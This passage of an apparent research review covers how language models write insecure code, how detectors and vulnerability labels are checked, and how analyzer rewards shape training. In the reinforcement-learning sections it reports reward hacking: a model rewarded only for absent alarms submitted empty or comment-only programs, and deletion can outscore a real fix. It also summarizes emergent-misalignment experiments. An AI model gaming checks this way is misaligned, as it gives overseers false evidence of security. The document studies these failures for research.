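Some flaws are easier to detect than to prevent. In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) modify internal representations linked to vulnerable code while the model is generating code. This reduced buffer overflows by 43% and SQL injections by 30% in Llama 3.1, but the use of predictable random numbers by only 11%. They report that their analysis could still detect that last flaw reliably, so they propose warning the user instead.

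### Which layers matter

A model can often explain a vulnerability it has just written. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, attributes this to a failure at the last layer. In this account, early layers register the risky pattern, but the signal has no effect through the middle of the network, and at the last layer the pressure to write fluent, correctly formatted code outweighs it. Using directions for individual types of flaw reduced insecure code by up to 74%. *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (2026), the preprint behind this account, reports that the explanation and the repair hold for five models and six types of flaw. Sandoval still considers it an open question how stable the single-layer explanation is across architectures and sizes.

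Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *DeepGuard* that signs of vulnerability can be spread over many layers and fade near the output, so they fine-tune models using several layers at once.

| Study | What it tested | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Steering a choice between two snippets | 13–15 of 32 |
| Lu and colleagues | Probes on cryptographic code | Middle to upper-middle |
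| Yan and Yao | Probes on whole layers | 9–11 of 32 for four types of flaw, the last for certificates |
| Melo and colleagues | Ordering pairs of C functions | 3–23 about equally, weaker at 27 |
| Huang and colleagues | Probes | Spread out, fainter near the output |
| Yu and colleagues | Probes and steering | The last |
| Sandoval | Tracing the signal through the network | Readable early, affects the code at the last |

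The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The layer where a probe detects security most accurately may not be the layer where changing the activations affects the code most, and neither is necessarily the layer that normally determines whether the code is secure. On Llama 3.1 8B, which three of the groups used, the results mostly point to the middle layers.

The results for the last layer are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues got their best results at that layer, while Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering late layers had almost no effect. One possible reason is that steering the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of token. It could make the placeholder `?` more likely in a database query without affecting anything that resembles a judgment about security.

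Lu and colleagues also tested directions built with the SCS-Code and Surgical Repair procedures. The Surgical Repair directions raised security by 0.2 to 4.9 points, less than CrypSteer did in every model. But the researchers applied all three methods at the middle layer and with the strength chosen for CrypSteer, so this is a poor test of Surgical Repair, which is meant for the last layer.

### A flaw, a topic or an intention

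A direction that changes the code could still represent something other than the flaw. For instance, if it tracked the topic of security, adding it might work like a reminder to be careful.

Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that much of the signal is specific to the mistake. Directions for the same mistake in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. Yet the shared direction raised security by 3.9 to 13.2 points on mistakes that weren't used to construct it. It could represent a general concept of secure code, or perhaps only a preference for newer functions and less predictable values.

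The unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the topic of security as well as to flaws. When Templeton and colleagues set it to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow that it otherwise avoided. A broad feature can therefore influence code, at least when it is set far above its normal range.

Insecure code can also be evidence of its writer's intentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code had the same flaws in both cases,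 but it suggested an assistant that harms its users only when the user hadn't asked for insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then looked for features behind this change. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

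These experiments show that a feature related to intention can cause broad misbehavior, but not that it causes ordinary SQL injection vulnerabilities. A model that habitually builds queries by joining strings may have no malicious persona active, so a detector built on this feature could miss the flaw. Training the model to suppress the feature might make its answers less hostile without making its database queries safer.

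### Consequences for training

The distinction between activations A and B matters most when a detector is used as a training signal. If the detector measures B, training can lower the detector's score by suppressing B while A still produces the joined string.

A model can also start writing secure code while the security score at an influential head barely changes. Yan and Yao gave the model written hints about mistakes to avoid, a technique from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), and selected the cases where a hint turned a vulnerable program into a secure one. In those cases, the activations at the most influential head moved clearly, but almost perpendicular to the security direction (cosine smaller than 0.02), so a reward based on the security score at that head would have given the improvement almost no credit.

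Training directly on secure code does not use the detector, but its effects can be uneven. When Yan and Yao fine-tuned the model on 5,000 secure, working programs, the share of its code that was vulnerable fell from 64.7% to 23.5% on deserialization but rose from 54.9% to 70.6% on cross-site scripting.

Developers who still want to train against an internal score can first check whether steering the model along the same direction can make its code both more and less secure. A score that passes is a better candidate for training, although training could later weaken the connection between the direction and the code. For path traversal in Llama 3.1 8B, whole-layer probes were more than 70% accurate, but no form of steering that Yan and Yao tried clearly reduced the flaw. A penalty based on those probes would train the model to change activations that haven't been shown to affect whether an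 attacker can reach files outside the intended directory.

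## How can we establish whether code is really secure?

The most direct way to find out whether an attacker can reach files outside the intended directory is to try requesting one. If a request for `../../secret.txt` returns such a file, the code is vulnerable, regardless of what CodeQL or a probe indicated. A failed request is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, because a different request might work.

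Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, give a definition that makes this asymmetry precise. Let $Q$ be the set of all requests that a web application could receive. For each request $q$, let $P(q)$ be the decision that the intended policy calls for, and $P_{\text{impl}}(q)$ the decision that the code actually makes. The requests that exploit the application are

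$$\text{Vuln} = \{\,q\in Q : P(q)=\text{deny and } P_{\text{impl}}(q)=\text{allow}\,\}$$

An application is secure only if no possible request can breach its security. One working exploit is enough to show that it is vulnerable, but no finite number of failed attacks can rule out every breach when the possible requests are unlimited.

Failed attacks still provide some information. If $n$ randomly chosen inputs all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all inputs would succeed. After three million failures, that limit is about one in a million. But if only one particular 32-bit number triggers a flaw, one input in 4.3 billion succeeds. That many random tests would almost certainly miss it, while an attacker could find it by reading the source code.

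### Assumptions and surrounding code

Whether code is secure depends on the policy as well as the code, so `delete_invoice` can be harmless at one company and exploitable at another. A threat model states the assumed policy, who the attacker is, and what they can already do. Liu and colleagues point out that the source code is often the only real specification of a web application's access policy. Someone labeling `delete_invoice` may therefore have to infer the policy from the code they are judging.

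Whether a function is secure also depends on code outside it. The first version of `find_user` is harmless if every caller passes the name through `letters_only` first. Risse and colleagues (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied 151 functions that really were vulnerable and could not establish from the function alone that any of them was. For 82 of 90 functions labeled secure, they were also able to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

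*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a lower figure, 72%. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 138 vulnerable functions and classified 99 of them as requiring evidence from outside the function, most often from another function that it calls. The model had received a summary of each confirmed flaw, which probably made some functions look easier to judge than they were.

A probe that reads one function therefore has to predict a label that may depend on code outside that function. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) avoids yes-or-no verdicts on single functions for this reason. It measures how many known vulnerabilities a tool reports and how many findings a reviewer has to examine to confirm one. These measures suit a tool for reviewers, but a training reward must also score secure code.

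### Labels from alarms and past fixes

Analyzer alarms take less computing to produce than any other label, at a few seconds per program, but they miss any flaw that the analyzer's rules don't cover. The results also depend on the tool. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), Bearer rated about 65% of one model's code secure, while Bandit rated about 75% of the same code secure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) names missing application context as a main reason analyzers and experts disagree about AI-written code.

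Past security fixes provide labels with almost as little effort. A script finds the change that fixed a CVE, then labels every function in that change as vulnerable before it and secure afterwards. In *REEF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 30,987 patches for 4,466 CVEs this way, or about seven patches per CVE. VulSpot, the data set in *Beyond the Diff* (2026), contains 503,332 functions.

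The main problem is that a fix often changes functions unrelated to the flaw. The developers of the compression library zstd fixed CVE-2019-11922 by changing four functions. Big-Vul, a widely used data set, labels all four vulnerable. But three of the changes only added debugging messages. The fourth added a check that the output still fits in memory.

The "secure" labels can be wrong too. *Beyond the Diff* acknowledges that a fix may be incomplete and that code it did not touch may contain flaws nobody has found. While testing models on old access-control flaws, Liu and colleagues found that one model's patch for CVE-2023-31066 also fixed a second flaw, which had gone undiscovered for more than three years. A script would have labeled code containing that second flaw as secure.

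Even the recorded type of flaw can be wrong. The register lists the zstd flaw as a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, but the cause was the missing size check. Such details may also become scarcer. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would add information to the riskiest entries in its vulnerability database first.

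### Audits of vulnerability data sets

Two groups have checked samples of these labels by hand. Croft and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, asked whether the code was relevant to the flaw in the original report. Risse and colleagues applied a stricter test, asking whether the function was actually vulnerable. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each group accepted.

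| Data set | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | not tested | 65% |
| D2A | 29% | not tested |

D2A gets its labels by comparing analyzer warnings before and after code changes, so its poor result is a reason to be cautious about using such warnings as ground truth.

Formal quality checks can miss such problems. The data behind VulRepair, a system that repairs vulnerabilities, earned two quality badges from the computing society ACM. One badge required an independent audit, but *R+R* (2025) concludes that the audit did not effectively assess the quality of the data.

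*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested code by attacking it instead of reading it. The study covered all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, a newer data set with stricter labeling and fewer duplicates. For each function, an agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilt the old version of the program, worked out how the flaw might arise, and revised its inputs until one triggered the flaw or the agent reached a stopping point. It then ran the same input on the fixed version. On zstd, the agent found an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte block of memory, while the fixed version returned an error. The agent also ran the changed lines in the other three functions and found no fault.

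The agent confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. It tested another 22.3% without reaching a verdict, and could not test the remaining 1.5%. If the agent's verdicts are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Zhang and Chen each reviewed 581 of its decisions without knowing what it had decided, and agreed with at least 90% in every group.

These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the data sets' labels, because the agent accepted any real defect in the function, not just the one in the CVE. It also tested only the "vulnerable" labels. The "secure" labels are mostly unchanged, although about a tenth of the distinct functions labeled vulnerable also appear labeled secure.

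Zhang and Chen rescored five existing detectors with the corrected labels, and F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.27 for all five on both Big-Vul and DiverseVul. The corrections also changed the mix of vulnerable and secure functions, which may explain some of the drop. Retraining on the corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each data set. *VulContextBench* (2026) recounts that detectors had already scored worse on PrimeVul, whose developers had dealt with wrong labels and duplicates.

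### How label errors limit a detector's score

Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a share $t$ of the pairs in a test set contains a real vulnerability, and in the other pairs the two versions are equally secure. A perfect detector ranks every real pair correctly and, by luck, half of the others, so its expected win rate is

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

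If 54% of the pairs were real, as in Croft and colleagues' sample of Big-Vul, a detector that responded only to vulnerabilities could win at most 77% of them. The direction that Melo and colleagues computed won 87% to 88% of its pairs. Such a detector could win that many only if about three-quarters of the pairs were real.

The curated data set that Melo and colleagues used may be that accurate. If it isn't, their direction must partly measure something else, such as whether somebody later edited the code. Two other data sets gave similar results, SVEN (423 pairs), which is for research on secure code generation, and PreciseBugs (4,101 pairs). But the PreciseBugs labels also come from past fixes, so they could have the same weakness.

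### Expert review

Experts can consider context that a script ignores, but they are expensive and often disagree. Earlier audits typically covered only 50 to 100 functions per data set. Croft and colleagues judged 70 of the same Big-Vul functions as Risse and colleagues, and the two teams agreed on 77% of them. Chance would have produced 49% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, is therefore (0.77 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.55. Zhang and Chen compared their agent's verdicts on Big-Vul with those of Risse and colleagues and found the same kappa.

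A narrow question makes expert labels more reliable, which probably explains the near-complete agreement between Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers.

Using a language model as the reviewer costs less but introduces its own errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, models rated far less of the code as secure than the analyzers did and raised many false alarms, such as one model's report of a logging flaw in code that did no logging.

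### Tests that attack the program

A security test attacks the code and checks the result, rather than relying on a reviewer's opinion. For `find_user`, a test could create a database with two users, pass in `' OR '1'='1`, and fail the function if it returned either of them. Such a test rarely raises a false alarm, but it covers only the attacks its author thought of. It also needs to be paired with a functional test, because a version of `find_user` that always returned nothing would pass the security test.

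Liu and colleagues' benchmark, BAC-Bench, combines both kinds of test for 46 real access-control flaws. A patch has to block the exploit without denying legitimate requests. On average, models produced such a patch 38% of the time in a single attempt, and the best agent, Claude Code, did so 79% of the time. Much of the work is in the setup, since each test needs a running application with suitable accounts, roles and data.

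Several benchmarks, including the Endor Labs one described earlier, test newly written code in a similar way. BaxBench covers the server side of web applications, and CWEval covers shorter programs in several languages. SeCodePLT now includes C/C++ and Java as well as Python, but its tests have gaps. Yan and Yao found unit tests for only three of their five flaw types, and used those tests to check whether programs worked.

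Fuzzing automates the search for a damaging input by running a program on huge numbers of inputs and repeatedly modifying those that reach new parts of the code. Researchers usually combine it with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that reports memory errors as they happen. Without one, the stray byte in zstd would have been written to neighboring memory with no crash or error message.

Before fuzzing can start, someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test. Zhang and Chen cite Google's estimate that this typically takes several hours. A bug in the harness can also cause a false alarm. In the agent's first attempt on zstd, the sanitizer reported an illegal write that the harness had made. A researcher therefore has to check that the failure occurs in the code under test. Memory sanitizers also don't detect SQL injection or a missing permission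 check, which need separate tests.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input. An engineer states a property, such as "text from `name` never becomes part of the SQL command", and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof that the code has it. The proof would be short for the placeholder version of `find_user`, but it would have to assume, or separately show, that the database library keeps commands and data apart.

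Mistakes in a security proof are more likely to be in the stated property and the assumptions than in the checked reasoning. For example, an engineer could correctly prove that only logged-in users can run `delete_invoice`, while any logged-in customer could still delete everyone else's invoices. Writing a specification and a proof for each program usually takes a lot of skilled work, so it is hard to label thousands of training examples this way. Proofs are most useful for small, critical pieces of code, where a reliable "secure" label for one stated property is worth the effort.

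### When analyzers and attacks disagree

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) measured how often code that passes static analysis can be exploited. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security data sets, and neither tool flagged anything in 654 of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, then proposed 394 possible flaws in 235 of those 654 files and tried to exploit each one in an isolated environment. In 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654, it exploited a flaw in at least three of five attempts.

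This is not an estimate of how much clean-looking code is vulnerable. The agent never attacked the 419 files where it suspected no flaws, so the true share in this collection could be higher. But 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a set of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to ordinary programming, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws.

The same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, so it could repeat its mistakes. For example, it confirmed all 29 suspected cases of predictable random numbers, but showing that a program uses an ordinary random number generator may not amount to an attack. Pourleyli and colleagues did not attack the 701 flagged files, so their results don't show how many alarms were false.

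Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds in total, while the agents took about 29 hours and processed 96 million tokens. It would be difficult to run the agents on every attempt in a long training run, but reasonable to use them for an evaluation.

### Circular evaluations

Using analyzer labels for both training and evaluation causes a further problem. In a set of 100 programs like those that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, 39 would be vulnerable and CodeQL would flag 20, 13 of them correctly. If CodeQL's labels were used for evaluation, a detector that copied CodeQL exactly would get a perfect score, while one that flagged exactly the 39 vulnerable programs would be charged with 26 false alarms and 7 misses.

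| Detector | Judged by CodeQL | Judged by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies CodeQL | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 65%, recall 33% |
| Flags exactly the vulnerable programs | Precision 33%, recall 65% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

The perfect detector scores much worse than the copy of CodeQL when CodeQL's results are used as the correct answers, because every vulnerability that the perfect detector finds and CodeQL misses counts as a false alarm.

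Yan and Yao's study has this weakness, since they used CodeQL both to label their pairs of programs and to score the steered code. They partly acknowledge this, saying that their vulnerability rate is best read as the rate of detectable vulnerabilities. Wendlinger and colleagues wrote their contrasting examples by hand, so analyzer mistakes did not shape their security direction. But they scored the resulting programs with CodeQL and Sonar, another static analyzer, so an improvement on flaws that both tools miss would not have raised the score. Neither study can show that an internal detector recognizes vulnerabilities those analyzers miss.

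### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

In 2026, AI systems began finding large numbers of vulnerabilities that were later confirmed. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to give selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Outside security firms try to reproduce many of the findings, decide whether they are real, and report the confirmed ones to the software's maintainers.

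By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The models are less reliable at judging severity. In Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

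The 94.2% figure may not apply to the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic reviews the most severe ones first. It also includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model. Some of the confirmed findings may therefore be real bugs that an attacker could not exploit.

Maintainers can be much stricter. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of the data-transfer tool curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They accepted six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. These reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they are better evidence about unreviewed findings than about the 94.2% figure.

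VulnCheck, a security company, also argues that more than 1,600 duplicates cast doubt on the confirmation rate. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeat entries for bugs that its models had already found, so the bugs can still be real. Anyone who trained on these findings would have to remove the repeats. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, fewer than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in the public ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly correct and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

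Outsiders still have trouble checking the totals. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. The company now publishes details once the disclosure period for a finding ends, but not for flaws that its partners find in their own software and fix privately. Those flaws may account for much of the difference between the number of Anthropic's own candidates and the 129,000 verified flaws reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mozilla's result is easier to interpret because its developers fixed the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities they found while testing the model.

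For training detectors, a finding that someone has reproduced is a better label than a function that changed during a fix. But these systems mostly supply examples of vulnerable code. A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove the code is secure, though it is stronger evidence than most failed attacks. Most of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, so they would add little for detecting cross-site scripting or missing permission checks.

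Measuring what an AI system misses in real software is also hard, because nobody knows the total number of flaws. Planting flaws avoids this problem. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted, and the systems patched 43 of them. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so recall on them is only a rough guide.

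### A protocol for testing a detector

The following procedure would give a more trustworthy estimate of whether an internal detector recognizes insecure code:

1. Write a threat model for each task, and set aside some types of flaw entirely. A detector trained on SQL injection and cross-site scripting could face path traversal and missing permission checks in the test.
2. Take the training labels from past fixes whose flaws an attack has confirmed. Add pairs of versions from ordinary edits, labeling both versions the same, so that the detector can't succeed by recognizing older code.
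3. Keep the test projects out of the training data, including copies of their functions. Prefer fixes that became public after the language model's own training data ended, because the model may remember earlier ones.
4. Have the model write new code for the test tasks and run functional tests on it. Report programs that don't work separately, so that the model gets no credit for code that is secure only because it does nothing.
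5. Attack the working programs with prepared exploits, then with an AI attacker from a different developer and a fixed budget. Check that each prepared exploit succeeds on a known vulnerable version and fails on a known fixed one. Record undecided cases as undecided instead of counting them as secure.
6. Give experts a random sample of both flagged and unflagged programs, without telling them what the detector, the analyzers or the attacks indicated.

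Experts need to review unflagged programs in the last step to measure recall. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 working programs. Experts review 100 flagged programs and find 60 vulnerable, then review 100 unflagged programs and find 15 vulnerable. At those rates, an estimated 120 of the 200 flagged programs and 120 of the 800 unflagged programs are vulnerable. The detector's precision is therefore 60%, but its recall is 50%. If the experts had reviewed only flagged programs, they could not have estimated how many vulnerable programs the detector missed.

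With a sample of this size, the share of unflagged programs that are vulnerable could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, which puts recall between about 41% and 65%. Halving the uncertainty in that share would require reviewing about four times as many unflagged programs.

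## What happens when a static analyzer supplies the training reward?

Analyzers are often fast enough to score every attempt in a large training run, so several research groups have used analyzer alarms as the reward for training models. The models learned to write code that raises fewer alarms, and at least some of that code is safer. It is hard to tell how much safer, because most of these studies used the same analyzer to supply the reward and measure the result.

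### When deleting code pays more than fixing it

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined an analyzer's verdict with ordinary unit tests in a simple and fairly typical reward:

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{security}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

Here $r_{\text{security}}$ is 1 if the analyzer raises no alarm and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{tests}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes, and $\alpha$ sets how much security counts. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

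Suppose a program lets visitors choose how to sort a list of users. A placeholder can't stand for a column name in SQL, so the secure version checks the name against a list:

```python
def sorted_users(db, column):
    if column not in ("name", "email"):
        raise ValueError("unknown column")
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users ORDER BY " + column)
```

This is safe, but a pattern rule like Bandit's flags it anyway, because the program builds an SQL command from pieces. Assume that the program has ten tests, that two of them use `sorted_users`, and that the rest of the program runs without it. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the rewards are:

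| Version | Tests passed | Alarm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, no check on the column | 10 of 10 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Fixed, as above | 10 of 10 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Function deleted | 8 of 10 | No | 0.9 |

Deletion earns more than the fix whenever $\alpha$ is above one-sixth. If the analyzer recognized the check, the fix would earn 1, more than deletion. Developers could also withhold the security credit from any program that fails a test, which would cut the reward for deletion to 0.4. But the fixed and vulnerable versions would still both earn 0.5, so the reward would not encourage the model to add the check.

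In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded their model only for the absence of analyzer alarms, and it learned to submit empty programs or nothing but comments.

### Training against a purpose-built analyzer

Yao and colleagues wrote their own analyzer for their main system, REAL. It covers 18 types of flaw and mostly uses taint tracking. When it can't tell whether a step makes untrusted data safe, it tends to raise an alarm, so it should miss fewer flaws than most commercial tools but wrongly flag secure code more often.

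They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on new tasks from two collections. SecCodePLT+ covers many types of flaw, and SafeSQL covers only SQL injection. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | No alarm | Both | SafeSQL: works | No alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
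| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyzer only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyzer | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The combined reward was clearly better than either part alone. Perhaps the most worrying result is in the tests-only row, where training a model just to write working database code raised the share of programs with an alarm from 12% to 94%. Even an imperfect security reward may be worth having if it prevents that increase.

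However, the "no alarm" columns come from the analyzer that supplied the reward, so they leave out any flaw that it can't detect.

One comparison suggests that false alarms may also have affected the results. A model the researchers trained to imitate secure reference solutions wrote working code for 86.6% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, but only 51.2% of its programs avoided an alarm. The model may have learned what the solutions did without learning what made them secure. Or the analyzer may flag a good deal of secure code, in which case some of REAL's lead comes from avoiding harmless patterns that trigger alarms. Running the analyzer on the reference solutions would help settle this.

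One SafeSQL example gives some evidence of real improvement. The smallest model first joined the user's text into the query, then switched to placeholders, which remove the injection vulnerability regardless of which tool checks for it. It later fixed a mistake in the query's logic and converted the prices to numbers.

### Bandit as both reward and judge

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used a reward that gave Bandit's result a weight of 0.4 and working code a weight of 0.6. Their small model rarely passed any tests, so they gave partial credit within the working-code score: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and the rest for passing tests.

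This study also measured security with Bandit, on only 20 programming-contest problems. Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, including those from the model before reinforcement learning, so every attempt received the same 0.4 for security and the security score provided no training signal. The mean reward was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version of the model, so nearly all of it came from the security score. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20 problems and passed at least one test on just one of them.

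Contest problems seldom involve databases or passwords, so Bandit had little to find. Bandit can also find no problems in code that doesn't work. In a larger comparison of untrained models, Sijwali and Saha found that StarCoder2-7B passed Bandit 99.7% of the time, the best score of three models, but only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python and 1.3% passed all their tests. The study is a pilot of the partial-credit idea and provides almost no evidence about whether an analyzer reward improves security.

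### A reward model trained on past vulnerabilities

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the analyzer with a language model that classifies programs as vulnerable or not. They argue that analyzers cover too few types of flaw, run too slowly, and often can't check code that doesn't compile on its own.

The reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained mainly on labeled vulnerabilities and fixes from real projects. The researchers first trained it to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on further examples. While training the code-writing model, they tell the reward model which type of flaw to look for, since they designed each task to invite a particular one.

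On four collections of labeled code, the reward model's recall averaged 81% and its precision 59%. If half of each collection is vulnerable, as the published figures suggest, the model also flagged nearly 60% of the secure code. Its AUROC would then average about 0.61, roughly what CodeQL and Semgrep achieved on the GPT-4o programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. On PrimeVul, it would have flagged 81% of vulnerable functions and 80% of secure ones, hardly better than guessing. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels, but the model is a noisy training signal.

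Writing tests for 24,000 tasks would have been expensive, so Wu and colleagues compared each attempt with the original model's answer to the same task instead:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term is 1 for correctly presented code. The vulnerability term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model classifies the code as secure and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those ranges. The syntax-tree term $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures how similar the program's syntax tree is to the original answer's, from 0 to 1.

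An unchanged vulnerable program scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A fix with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 7.6. An empty program scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model no longer benefits from submitting nothing. But deleting a risky function that makes up a fifth of the program stays within the length limit. If the similarity is still 0.8, the deletion scores 7.6, the same as the fix.

Wu and colleagues measured the outcome with two outside benchmarks, which makes their evaluation the most independent among the three reinforcement learning studies. CyberSecEval checks code with static rules, and CWEval runs tests on it.

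| Model | Secure on CyberSecEval | Secure on CWEval | Functionality score on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4% → 68.7% | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1 → 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2 → 56.1 |

Training with the noisy reward made every model more secure on both benchmarks without much loss of functionality. CWEval has only 119 tasks, though, and the gains there were one, eleven and six tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, security averaged over both benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. Training without the vulnerability reward raised it only to 48.1%, so the improvement depended on the reward model's verdicts.

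### Preference training on pairs

Developers can also use security labels for preference training, without letting the model search freely for high-scoring code. This training uses pairs of answers to the same task, one secure and one vulnerable, and makes the secure answer relatively more likely. The pairs can come from past fixes or from an analyzer that flags one answer and passes the other.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, start from a version that concentrates on the tokens where the two answers differ. For `find_user`, those would be the joined string in one answer and the placeholder in the other. The main part of the loss is

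$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(c^+) - s(c^-)] - \gamma\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $s$ adds up the log-probabilities of the differing tokens and divides by the length of the answer, $c^+$ is the secure answer, and $c^-$ is the vulnerable one. A second part keeps the shared tokens likely, so that the model doesn't forget how to write the rest of the function.

With the published settings, $\beta$ = 10 and $\gamma$ = 5.4, scores of −0.2 for the secure answer and −0.5 for the vulnerable one give a loss of about 2.5. If training lowers the vulnerable answer's score to −1.0, the loss falls to 0.07, and further training on that pair changes the model little. This is one reason the pressure is gentler than in reinforcement learning. The other is that the answers are fixed in advance, so training never rewards the model for finding a new way to evade the analyzer.

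Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. They then added the secure copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracted 1.5 times the vulnerable copy's. With only 803 training pairs, this method raised the share of answers that passed both CodeQL and the unit tests in all six models, by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points. However, the evaluation has just 17 tasks, which the researchers also used to choose the factor of 1.5. More convincingly, the share also rose in every model on 12 tasks with types of flaw missing from the training pairs.

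Preference training can still damage a model. Wu and colleagues tested ProSec, an earlier method that trains on synthetic pairs. It raised CodeLlama's security on CyberSecEval from 64.5% to 77.0%, more than their own method did. But the model's functionality score on the same benchmark fell from 36.3 to 13.9, and its share of secure programs on CWEval fell from 23.5% to 16.0%. The CWEval drop may come mostly from broken programs failing the benchmark's tests.

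### Optimizing the instructions

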